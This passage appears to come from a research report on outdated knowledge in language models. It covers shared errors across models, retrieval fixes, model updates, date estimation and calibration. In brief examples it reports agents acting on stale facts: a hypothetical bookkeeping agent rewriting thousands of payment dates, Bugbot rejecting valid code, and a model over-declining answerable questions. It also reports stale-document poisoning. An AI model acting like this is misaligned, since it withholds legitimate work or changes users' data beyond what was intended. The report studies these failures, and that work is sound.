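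*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) found an even smaller benefit from pairing different families when models' judgments of true and false claims were read from their activations. With one method, the pairing lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. Shared mistakes also depend on how often each model is wrong, so a partner's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of its greater independence.

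Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. With an average correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. On legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

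None of these studies separates outdated knowledge from other causes. A hard question or a tempting wrong option can also mislead many models. In Chen's tests, 67 models from 21 companies all failed the same 17 of 330 math problems, even though nothing in the problems had gone out of date.

### When everyone relies on the same algorithm

Economists and computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field contains the same variety. An outdated fact is a similar shock, because it affects every copy of a model at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without a shock.

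In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire from the same candidates, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, with the same errors, whereas its own evaluator would have judged the candidates afresh. The researchers proved that, under fairly general conditions, there are cases in which each firm does best by choosing the algorithm, yet both would make better hires on average if neither used it.

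The size of this harm is uncertain. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But particular people can still be harmed. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings had been random and unrelated. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates whom independent human recruiters would also have rejected.

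### Agents that act on old facts

An outdated answer has no effect until someone acts on it. An agent carries out a task by running commands and editing files, so it can act on an outdated fact before anyone reads it.

The clearest evidence comes from programming. Most programs use packages of code that other people maintain, and the programmer has to say which version to use. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two coding agents 60 tasks, three times each, and counted how often they chose a version that was not the latest:

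| Package system | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Cargo and Go | 6 of 56 | 5 of 48 |
| npm and PyPI | 0 of 30 | 0 of 31 |
| All | 42 of 146 (29%) | 54 of 139 (39%) |

*Runs in which an agent did not add the package are left out.*

Agents did well where a standard command finds the latest version. GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests code automatically, has no such command, so both agents relied on memory. For one common component, they wrote version 4 when 7.0.1 was current. Models from two companies made the same kind of error in every run. This is much closer to the minimum wage example than to a correlation of 0.1.

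An old version often still works, and the agents sometimes chose one deliberately so that the code would run with older software, but it may lack security fixes. In a collection of real code changes, *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) found that agents chose a version with a known vulnerability 2.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% for people. Fixing the vulnerability required moving to a new major version in 37% of cases for agents, compared with 13% for people. Agents that recall versions from years ago would produce this pattern, though other causes could too.

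Models also call outdated functions within a package. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier study in which 25% to 38% of models' function calls were to deprecated functions, which the package's maintainers advise against using and may remove. In their own test, they gave 11 older models, such as GPT-4o mini, prompts that described a recent change to a function. About a quarter of the programs the models wrote still didn't follow the change.

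Some models replace correct new information with old information. A post on Google's developer forum describes using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to tidy speech transcripts. When a speaker said "Claude Sonnet 5", the model changed it to "Sonnet 3.5". Telling the model never to change version numbers worked about one time in three. Someone who read only the tidied transcript would see no sign of the change.

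Users of Bugbot, Cursor's automated code reviewer, describe a more visible version of the error. According to *Cursor Bugbot doesn't know iOS / Xcode 26 exists*, Bugbot reported a bug in every code change that checked for Apple's iOS 26, wrongly treating that version as nonexistent. In *FALSE BUG*, from June 2025, Bugbot rejected a valid model name, claiming that "Claude 4" did not exist. These are individual reports, so they don't show how common the problem is.

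Sharma and colleagues saw similar disbelief when they added a program that blocked old versions and named the current one. In 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek treated the message as a possible attack, and in one its reasoning included the claim that "v7 doesn't exist". Some suspicion was reasonable, because the message appeared in a tool's output with no named author. DeepSeek usually accepted the correction eventually.

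Facts can also go out of date during a session. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which an agent had looked something up and the user later asked a question that depended on the result. People judged whether the agent should check again, given how much time had passed. An agent's score is the average of how often it checked when people thought it should and how often it didn't check when they thought it shouldn't, so an agent that always checks scores 50%.

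None of the 18 models scored above 65%, even when every message had a timestamp. The timestamps made most models check more often in general, including when people thought it unnecessary. They also checked more often in longer conversations, perhaps because they judged elapsed time by the number of messages. Newer models may do better. However, *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that telling agents how much time remained changed the results of timed negotiations, which suggests that they often didn't keep track of the time themselves.

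### A hypothetical case with payment records

In an invented example, a software company sells a bookkeeping agent to 2,000 small businesses. Every night, the agent checks new payment records and corrects obvious typing errors. Its model has a June 2026 cutoff, receives no date in the prompt and assumes that the year is 2026. On Monday, January 4, 2027, each business records 40 payments. The agent treats these payment dates as being in the future, and so treats "2027" as a typing error for "2026".

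If the agents at one business in ten act on this, they move 8,000 payments back by a year in one night. Customers who have paid may then get reminders, and the businesses' accounts for both years will be wrong. Human bookkeepers also mistype the year in January, but they are unlikely to change the year on every new payment at 200 businesses on the same night.

None of the studies or user reports above describes a large-scale destructive event of this kind. But none of them was a search for such events, and a company that suffered one might not make it public.

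Differences between sessions would limit the damage. Some businesses may include the date in their instructions, and others may have invoices that make the year clear, so the example assumes that only one agent in ten makes the error. But if the software company writes one prompt for all its customers, the sessions will differ less. Even a correct date might not prevent the error, since Gemini 3 sometimes explained one away.

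Permissions provide a firmer limit. If each agent can change only five records a night without a person's approval, the total falls from 8,000 to 1,000. If agents can only suggest changes, no record changes until someone approves it. A second copy of the model would be a poor approver because it would probably make the same assumption about the year, while an ordinary program that compares each date with the computer's clock would avoid that error.

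Backups make the changes reversible if someone notices in time. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and no one finds the error until March, the original dates may be gone. A wrong year is also easier to overlook than a missing record. Sharma and colleagues mention a system that takes a snapshot of the files an agent is working on so that it can undo a destructive action.

The similarity between copies also makes this error easier to find in advance. In December, the software company could run a test copy many times on sample records dated January 2027. If some runs change the year, the company can expect the same from its customers' agents and correct the shared prompt before the new year.

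## Retrieval, model updates and their limits

A provider can correct an outdated model by giving each session newer text, usually through web search, or by changing the weights that every session uses. Search is quicker and cheaper, but it has to succeed again in each session. New weights update every session at once, but any faults they introduce also affect every session.

### What search adds

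In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) tested models in April 2023 on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers they promised to keep current. Under a strict standard that allowed no false statements in an answer, GPT-4 got 28.6% right on its own and 75.6% with search results in the prompt. On facts that typically change within a year, its score rose from 12.0% to 59.2%.

The number of search results mattered more than their order. One result gave 61.4% and fifteen gave 77.6%. Sorting short extracts by date, with the newest closest to the question, gave 74.8%, compared with 72.4% for a random order.

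In that test, software ran a search for every question. Current systems usually let the model decide when to search and what to search for. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, tested such systems on 144 questions about fast-changing facts:

| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% |
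| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.8% | 16.0% |

All of these models except Qwen3.8 date from early 2026 or before. Some of the questions come from a set whose writers revised each question until leading models consistently failed it. GPT-5.4 scored 85.7% on the questions taken from FreshQA.

To answer correctly, a model has to detect that its training data may be out of date, search, get current documents, choose among conflicting ones, and rely on the right one. If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work about 77% of the time ($0.95^5$).

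### Deciding to search

Products differ in whether they search when they should. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked models 200 questions about news from two days in November 2025 and 200 general questions that needed no search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the general ones. In *Look It Up* (2025), four models searched on 87.5% to 93.9% of the questions that needed it.

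Mistral Small used its search tool on only 20% of the news questions. It got 38 of those 39 right, so the tool worked well when used. The comparison with GPT-5 mini isn't entirely fair, because Mistral Small's prompt limited searches to current information or obscure facts. GPT-5 mini never received that instruction because of an error in the test software.

The wording of a question partly determines whether a model searches. More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, either a year or a word such as "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan scored the models from −1 to 1, giving credit for searching and answering correctly and penalizing most answers given without a search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a time cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on questions without one.

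A model probably has even less warning that a fact is outdated than it had with these questions. It has no answer for a news event it has never encountered, but when asked for a tax threshold, it can give a familiar figure that was right for years. The question "What is the tax-free threshold?" also contains no word that suggests a recent change.

### Getting current documents

Many retrieval systems compare texts using embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "The threshold is 12,000" and "The threshold is 14,000" have almost the same embedding, so a search for the threshold finds both and can't identify the current one. *HoH* (2025) found in tests that retrieval systems returned outdated passages slightly more often than current ones when they did not account for time.

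*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a system that records when a new value replaces an old one. On changing facts such as software settings and version numbers, a small model using ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value 15% to 40% of the time. The new system reduced this to about zero. It took about two seconds per retrieval, compared with 16 to 18 seconds for methods that have a language model check the results. Recognizing a replacement is probably easier for a version number than for a legal rule, which a new law may change only for some people.

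Hu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 did much worse with other companies' search tools than with its built-in one.

### Ranking by date

A search system usually fetches many passages and then ranks them, and it may use a language model for the ranking. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether a date alone affects the ranking. They had seven models rank 100 passages for each query. They then added an invented publication date to each passage, from 1926 for the top-ranked to 2025 for the bottom-ranked, and had the models rank the passages again.

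The top ten passages became newer in every model, by an average of 0.8 to 4.8 years depending on the model and the test collection. The largest move by a single passage was 95 places. The dates were one year apart, so a shift of 4.8 years means that the passages in the new top ten had previously ranked about tenth on average, compared with between fifth and sixth for the original top ten. A complete reversal of the list would have made the top ten 90 years newer, so the dates influenced the ranking but did not dominate it.

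In a second test, models chose between two passages that people had rated equally relevant. Fang and colleagues then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025. Llama 3 8B changed its choice for 25% of pairs and Qwen2.5 72B for 9%.

Both tests gave the older date to whichever passage the model had preferred, so random changes in the model's choices would also look like a preference for newer text. Repeating the tests with the dates swapped would show how much of the effect comes from the dates. The models tested are also old, with GPT-4o among the newest.

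A preference for newer pages helps someone who wants the current tax threshold but harms someone who asks about an accident in 2019. This may partly explain why web search helped more with recent events than with older ones in the tests on German law. Publication dates are also easy to update, since a website may show a new date after someone fixes a typo.

### Reading the documents and believing them

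In August 2026, researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, in a prompt that gave the date. The model searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed that he was, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. The search query contributed to the error, because a query that contains the old name tends to find old pages.

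*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested seven model configurations on facts that had changed after the models' training cutoffs, giving all of them the same search results. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when a model relied on the short extracts in the results list, compared with 1.3% when it opened a page and cited it.

Models may open pages for different questions than those they answer from extracts, so this comparison doesn't prove that reading the page made the difference. In a second, more convincing test, Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs when it had to find the right page itself, and none when that page was in the prompt. Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in its prompt.

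To see why, Walters and colleagues estimated which club each layer of a model favored. Even when Qwen3-8B failed, the page had often affected its computation. In those cases, the new club led in some of the upper layers before the old one overtook it in the last few.

An outdated document can also make a model wrong on a question it would otherwise answer correctly. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules. They took questions that a model answered correctly by itself and added one outdated recommendation. With a neutral heading, the addition made a Llama model wrong on 30% of the questions and a Qwen model wrong on 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document in a conflict, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. These higher rates partly measure how well the models follow instructions.

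Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old recommendation and a current date from either before or after it was replaced, and the models' answers changed only slightly. When the prompt also gave the day the recommendation stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. This is not very surprising, because no one can tell from a publication date when a recommendation ended. A retrieval system should therefore store the end date and show it to the model.

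Hu and colleagues found that most of the remaining failures in their two best systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came after the search had found documents containing the answer. They gave each model only those documents, then added the other search results back. If the model was right the first time and wrong the second, the other documents had caused the error.

They then built fixed sets of documents to see which kinds do the most harm. GPT-5.4 mini got these scores:

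| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only those with the answer | 70.8% |
| With outdated pages | 64.6% |
| With outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 55.6% |
| With republished and invented claims as well, web addresses shown | 43.1% |
| The same, web addresses hidden | 34.0% |

A model that chooses the newest page can give a wrong answer, because that page may address a slightly different question. For example, a model asked who has won Album of the Year most often may find a 2026 page that names Taylor Swift, who has the most wins among artists but not overall.

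GPT-5.4 mini's score on the fourth set rose from 43.1% to 57.6% when it judged each document before answering. The same step lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 34.8% to 19.8%, so it isn't a safe default for every model.

### Filtering by date of validity

When a collection records the period in which each version of a text applied, software can remove the wrong versions before the model sees them:

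1. Extract the date that matters from the question. For a legal dispute, this is usually when the events happened, not today's date.
2. Drop every version that was not in force on that date.
3. Search the versions that remain.

If $t$ is the relevant date, the second step keeps

$$V(t) = \{\,d : \text{start}_d \le t < \text{end}_d\,\}$$

where $d$ is a version of a text. A current version has no end date yet, so its end counts as infinitely late.

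Retrieval with a date filter produced large gains on questions about German law. When Prior and colleagues removed the filter for some of their questions, accuracy dropped substantially.

In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined such a filter with training. Their agent can search the web or a database of 16 major Chinese statutes, in which every article has start and end dates. In one example, an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004 depends on whether a recorded will can override a notarized one. It could not under the old Inheritance Law, but China's Civil Code changed the rule in 2021. The filter removes the Civil Code article before the search begins.

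The third step combines three searches, which look for exact keywords, similar meaning and shared words. An article's score is

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{3}{60 + r_1} + \frac{2}{60 + r_2} + \frac{1}{60 + r_3}$$

where $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ are its ranks in those searches. An article that comes second in all three scores 0.097. One that comes first for keywords but tenth in the other two scores 0.092, so the first article ranks higher.

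Fan and colleagues trained the agent, a model with 7 billion parameters, by rewarding correct answers. It learned to put dates in its searches without a separate reward for doing so. Across the main tests it wrote 502 searches with a date, while other search agents built on the same model wrote 97 to 227. These are counts rather than shares of all searches, so an agent that searched more often would tend to have a higher count.

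The agent's largest gain was in reciting the version of a statute that applied in a given year. It scored 96.7 out of 100 for overlap with the official text, and the best competitor, DeepSeek-V3.2, scored 63.3. But DeepSeek had to recite from memory, so most of that gap probably comes from the agent's access to the database. On the other six tasks, the agent averaged 49.1 and DeepSeek 48.4, which is still a good result for the agent because its model is much smaller.

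The filter fails if it gets the date wrong. Prior and colleagues searched for the date with a fixed text pattern, which could miss a phrase like "the spring before last". A dispute with several dates may need several searches. For a retroactive law, the database has to use the beginning of the period the law governs as the start date, rather than the day it was signed. The US law of July 4, 2025, raised the standard deduction for the whole year, so a database that starts the new amount on July 4 would return the old amount for a question about May.

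Ranking documents by date is a weaker substitute when no one has recorded these periods. Ahmed and colleagues found that it reduced errors from outdated documents by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate. It helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could move outdated documents up the ranking.

### Changing the weights

Developers can also update the model itself:

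| Method | What it changes | What it can break | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pre-training | Knowledge of many subjects | Older knowledge and trained behavior | Highest, and usually includes new post-training |
| Realignment to a later year | Which of several known answers the model gives | Answers about earlier periods | One round of fine-tuning |
| Weight changes for each period | Knowledge and language of that period | Answers for which the system picks the wrong period | One smaller training run per period |
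| Editing single facts | One association | Consistency with related facts | Low per fact, but someone has to find each one |

Further pre-training is the only one of these methods that can add a year of news, science and law to a model together. The main danger is that the model forgets older material, such as old statutes that courts still apply, which a legal model may lose if it trains only on new ones. Prior and colleagues report that in an earlier study, *ChronosLex*, training in chronological order improved performance on later legal texts when the researchers combined it with methods that limit forgetting.

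*Set the Clock* (2024) proposed realignment for pre-trained models, whose training text mixes many years. If a model has learned both the 2019 and the 2022 holder of an office, fine-tuning can teach it to prefer the later one. Realignment adds no new facts, so it can't supply the name of someone who took office after the training data ended. It could also strengthen a model's bias toward newer laws.

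Nylund and colleagues proposed a way to store a period as a change in weights in 2024. A developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on text from one year and subtracts the original weights:

$$\tau_{2024} = \theta_{2024} - \theta$$

Adding $\tau_{2024}$ to the original model moves it toward 2024, and averaging the changes for two different years can approximate a time between them. *LexTempus*, another system that Prior and colleagues describe, leaves the main weights unchanged and trains small add-on modules, called adapters, for different legal periods. A separate component chooses the adapter that fits the question. This prevents older law from being overwritten, but the system lacks information about a new law until it has been trained on text about it.

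Editing a single fact in a model after an election may not update the facts that depend on it. For example, an edit that changes the answer to "Who is the mayor of New York?" may not change the answer to "Which party does the mayor belong to?" The experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues show how narrow an edit can be, since changing the year that a model's verb tenses imply barely changed the year it states. For one or two prominent facts, a line in the system prompt is easier to write and remove than an edit.

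### Replacing a model

When a provider replaces a model, every session that uses the new one gains its knowledge and its faults on the same day. Suppose the old model gets 5% of questions wrong and the new one 4%:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 935 | 15 |
| **Old model wrong** | 25 | 25 |

*Invented numbers, for 1,000 questions.*

With a million such questions a day, errors fall from 50,000 to 40,000. But 15,000 of the remaining errors are new, and they affect people who had good reason to trust the answers. Claude Opus 5.5 similarly did better than Opus 4.6 on Chinese law under the old statutes but worse under the new code.

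In a staged release, the provider first sends a small share of sessions to the new model. At 1%, the new model in the example would make about 150 new errors a day instead of 15,000, and the provider can stop the release if it notices them. While both models are running, the provider can also give them the same questions and check where their answers differ. This would reveal the 15 new errors in the table but miss any of the 25 shared errors where both models give the same wrong answer.

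None of this works unless the provider recognizes the error. Users will complain about a refusal, but an outdated tax figure looks like a correct one. A staged release can also reveal only the errors that occur while it runs. A model that reached all users in November 2026 could still fail on January 1, 2027, when the year in the date line changes.

### Tests with future dates

Before release, a provider can test a model with dates from the whole period it expects to offer it. For Claude Fable 5.1, that period would last until at least September 2027. Useful dates include the first day of each year, February 29, 2028, and days on which known laws take effect.

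Some answers should change with the date. If parliament passed a higher tax threshold before the cutoff, to take effect on January 1, the model should give the old figure for December 31 and the new one for January 1. Most other answers should stay the same, but a few will flip because any small change in the prompt flips some answers. At the median rate of 6.6% for ordinary dates, 66 of 1,000 answers would switch between right and wrong. If each switch were equally likely to help or hurt, the net change would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{66}$, or about 8 answers. A net loss of 25 would be about three standard deviations, enough to deserve investigation.

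Agents need to be tested on realistic files as well as on questions. The bookkeeping company in the earlier example could check whether its agent leaves payments dated January 2027 alone. If the provider's server adds the date, outside developers may be unable to run such tests properly, so the provider would have to run them or let developers set the date.

However, a test that changes only the date line can't show how the model will react to an unexpected election result or a war, because the prompt still contains no news from 2027. It could also miss a backdoor that responds to unfamiliar news.

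### New questions after each change

Providers can cover part of that gap by testing again whenever a major law or office-holder changes. After New York's change of mayor, they could ask who is mayor now, who was mayor in December 2025, and who holds an office that didn't change hands. The first question detects an outdated answer, the second detects a model that applies the new fact to the past, and the third shows whether a correction has made other answers wrong. Running all three with and without search would show whether the problem is in the weights or the search.

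Tests of retrieval need new questions. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro, without internet access, scored 74.3% on FreshQA but only 20.5% on questions from recent news. Many of FreshQA's answers were evidently in the model's training data, so a high score there no longer shows that a system can find new information.

The answer key can also go out of date. Hu and colleagues checked apparent failures by hand and found that some were errors in the key. Of those errors, 76% arose because the true answer had changed since the key was written. A tester using such a key would mark a current answer wrong and an outdated one right. Vu and colleagues planned for this by giving every FreshQA question a next review date.

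## How sure a model should be about the date and about old facts

A model without search can't check whether a fact has changed, but it can estimate how likely that is from how long ago its training data ended and how often facts of that kind change. It can roughly estimate both, even if no one has told it the date.

### Estimating the date without a clock

Suppose a model receives no date and its knowledge of events becomes sparse around March 2025. It can estimate the current date in four steps:

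1. Start from the apparent cutoff, March 2025.
2. Add about three months for the thin coverage just before a cutoff. The data then probably ends in June 2025.
3. Add the usual lag between cutoff and release, say eight months. Users first get the model at the end of February 2026.
4. Spread the estimate over the period of use, say 18 months, which ends in August 2027.

If use is spread evenly, the current date is equally likely to fall anywhere from 8 to 26 months after the cutoff. The mean is 8 + 18/2 = 17 months, or the end of November 2026, and the standard deviation is $18/\sqrt{12}$, about five months. Ten of the 18 months fall in 2026 and eight in 2027, so the model should give 2026 a probability of 56% and 2027 44%. It should practically rule out 2025, which is the year a model would give if it simply named the last year in its training data.

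The three months in the second step could be too few. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from each month and fitted a curve to the scores. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025 and reached its low level eight months later, in June 2026. Qwen3.8-27B's decline took three months. The right correction therefore depends on where in the decline a model places its apparent cutoff.

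Real dates support the other two figures. Anthropic and OpenAI publish retirement dates for their APIs, and *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)* lists cutoffs and releases:

| Model | Cutoff to release | Release to retirement | Average age of knowledge in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 14 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 10 | 16 | 18 |
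| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 21 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 32 | 23 |

*Months, assuming even use. Claude ages count from the reliable cutoff. OpenAI has scheduled the last three retirements for December 2026 and January 2027.*

The columns average 8, 19 and 18 months. But the latest models reach users sooner, two months after the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.1 and four months for GPT-6 Astra. If a model were released three months after its cutoff and used for a year, it would be in use from 3 to 15 months after the cutoff, with a mean of 9. A model can't learn this from its training text, which describes older models, so the developer would have to supply the newer figures in post-training.

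Use also isn't spread evenly over a model's deployment. OpenAI (2026) removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but left it in the API. By then the model accounted for 0.1% of daily traffic, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026). If use falls steadily to zero over the 18 months, the average session happens a third of the way through, and the mean drops from 17 months to 14.

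Despite this uncertainty, a model should be willing to name a year, because many tasks need one. A model that declines to state a year still assumes one when it decides whether a payment dated 2027 is a typing error. If it states its guess, the user can at least correct it. The model can also use its range of possible dates to interpret new evidence. If a log file contains entries from April 2027, only April to August 2027 remain from the original range.

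### How quickly facts expire

If a kind of fact changes at a constant rate of $k$ times per year, the chance that it has not changed after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = e^{-kt}$$

The table applies this to the range of ages above, with rates chosen for illustration. A rate of 0.25 means a head of government stays in office for four years on average.

| Fact | Changes per year | 8 months | 17 months | 26 months |
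|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 0.001 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Head of government | 0.25 | 85% | 70% | 58% |
| Yearly tax threshold | 1 | 51% | 24% | 11% |

A model can use these figures without the exact date. The chance that the head of government is still in office averages 71% over the range from 8 to 26 months, almost the same as at the 17-month mean. Even without the date or recent news, a model can therefore describe its answer as probably right but well short of certain.

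Discounting every kind of fact at the same rate as it ages doesn't work. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) gives an example from medical records. If a system discounts everything using the same 90-day shelf life, old blood pressure readings outrank a genetic mutation that the patient will always have.

The formula also fails when a fact changes on fixed dates. A threshold that changes every January 1 has a 100% chance of being current on December 31 and no chance the next day, so the last row of the table is wrong at every age. For the model whose data ends in June 2025, the 2025 threshold is out of date before anyone uses the model. It can give the 2026 figure only if the government had announced it before the data ended.

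Elections combine both patterns. If $p$ is the chance that an election replaces the head of government, then after one election

$$S(t) = e^{-kt}(1-p)$$

where $k$ now covers only unscheduled changes, such as resignations and deaths. Take $k = 0.1$ and $p = 0.4$. After 17 months, the chance that the same person is in office is 87% if there was no election and 52% if there was one. The constant-rate answer of 70% is wrong in both cases. Once a model has the date, it can usually tell which case applies.

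In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested the constant-rate formula on heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and company owners. They estimated each fact's rate of change from the number of times it had changed before the model's cutoff. Among facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the formula ranked a fact that had since changed above one that hadn't 71% of the time, where chance is 50%. For facts with no recorded change, it did no better than chance because it gave them all a rate of zero. A better method would start such facts at the average rate for their kind.

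### Scoring a stated confidence

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. If the true chance of being right is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected score is

$$E = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term is zero only when $p = q$, so the model does best by stating the true chance. For the head of government after 17 months, with $q = 0.7$, a model that states 70% has an expected score of 0.21. Stating 100% gives 0.30, and stating 50% gives 0.25.

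The score can also be applied to the year by adding up the squared differences over all candidate years. In the example above, a forecast of 56% for 2026 and 44% for 2027 has an expected score of 0.49. A forecast that gives equal shares to 2025, 2026 and 2027, which is close to a refusal, scores 0.67. Certainty about 2026 scores 0.89, and certainty about 2025 scores 2, the worst possible score.

To compute calibration error, a tester groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. The average can be misleading if old and new facts are in the same group. Suppose a model states 75% confidence in every answer on a test with equal numbers of questions about lasting facts and recent ones. If it gets 90% of the first kind right and 60% of the second, its overall accuracy is 75% and its calibration error is zero. But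 its confidence is 15 points too low for lasting facts and 15 points too high for recent ones. Anyone testing temporal calibration therefore has to report the error separately by kind of fact and by time since the cutoff.

### Do models lower their confidence after the cutoff?

Many models decline to answer more often when a question is about events after their cutoff, but the rate varies widely. In tests by Pęzik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of such questions, while gpt-oss-120b declined 32%.

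A high rate isn't necessarily good judgment. Li and colleagues put 1,800 financial questions from January to September 2026 to five models, once with a forced choice among four options and once with "I don't know" as a fifth. If a model knows a share $s$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its forced-choice accuracy is $s + (1-s)/4$, which gives a rough estimate of $s$:

| Model | Right when forced | Estimated share known | Answered when free to decline | Right among those answered |
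|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 38% | 3.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7% | 22% | 12.6% | 75.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.5% | 17% | 15.4% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 35.6% | 14% | 17.1% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 38.0% | 17% | 36.3% | 52.2% |

GPT-6 Astra was almost never wrong when it answered, but it answered fewer than a tenth of the questions whose answers it seems to have learned. Four of the nine months fall before Astra's reported cutoff. GPT-5.6 Terra, by contrast, answered about twice as many questions as it seems to have learned the answers to. These estimates of what the models learned are probably somewhat high, since a model can rule out an option without having learned the answer.

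Refusals may also depend on the date in a question rather than on the model's uncertainty. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, declined to answer 147 of 488 questions about events after its cutoff. It declined none of the 296 questions about earlier events, although it got more than half of them wrong.

Familiar but outdated answers are harder to catch. Elbadry and colleagues tried to detect changed facts in six older models of up to 9 billion parameters. Standard measures of uncertainty and correctness scored 49% to 56% on the ranking test, worse than the simple formula. A linear probe they trained to recognize changed facts from the models' activations scored 80% to 93%. The activations can't contain news from after the training data ended, so the probe probably picks up clues that a change was likely, such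 as an official's long time in office.

In a simulation where only 20% of the answers could be checked, the probe picked out 63% of the outdated ones, the formula 49%, and the uncertainty of the first token 45%. The formula doesn't require access to a model's activations, so a provider could apply it to a commercial model.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models to forecast scientific advances made after their cutoffs. The models were substantially overconfident, and all six dated the advances too late on average, by 9.5 months for GPT-5.4 and almost three years for GPT-4o. A model that dates advances too late may also rely on old facts for too long, though the study didn't test this.

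### Training a model to decline

Developers can train models to decline to answer, but the reward has to balance wrong answers against unnecessary refusals. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models on questions about dated facts, including questions that could not be answered from the accompanying text. Supervised fine-tuning made the models overconfident. Models trained with reinforcement learning recognized 20% more of the unanswerable questions but had a similar risk of overconfidence.

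Their reward may explain part of this. An exact answer earned 2 points, a correct "No Answer" earned 1, and every mistake earned 0. Suppose a model is 35% sure of an answer and 65% sure that none exists. Answering earns 0.70 points on average and declining earns 0.65, so the model scores higher by giving an answer that is probably wrong. But Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that rewarding admissions of ignorance more heavily may make a model too conservative.

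A clearer approach is to state the required confidence. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to answer only if its probability of being correct exceeds a given number. The number should depend on the stakes. If a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $c$ and declining is worth 0, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

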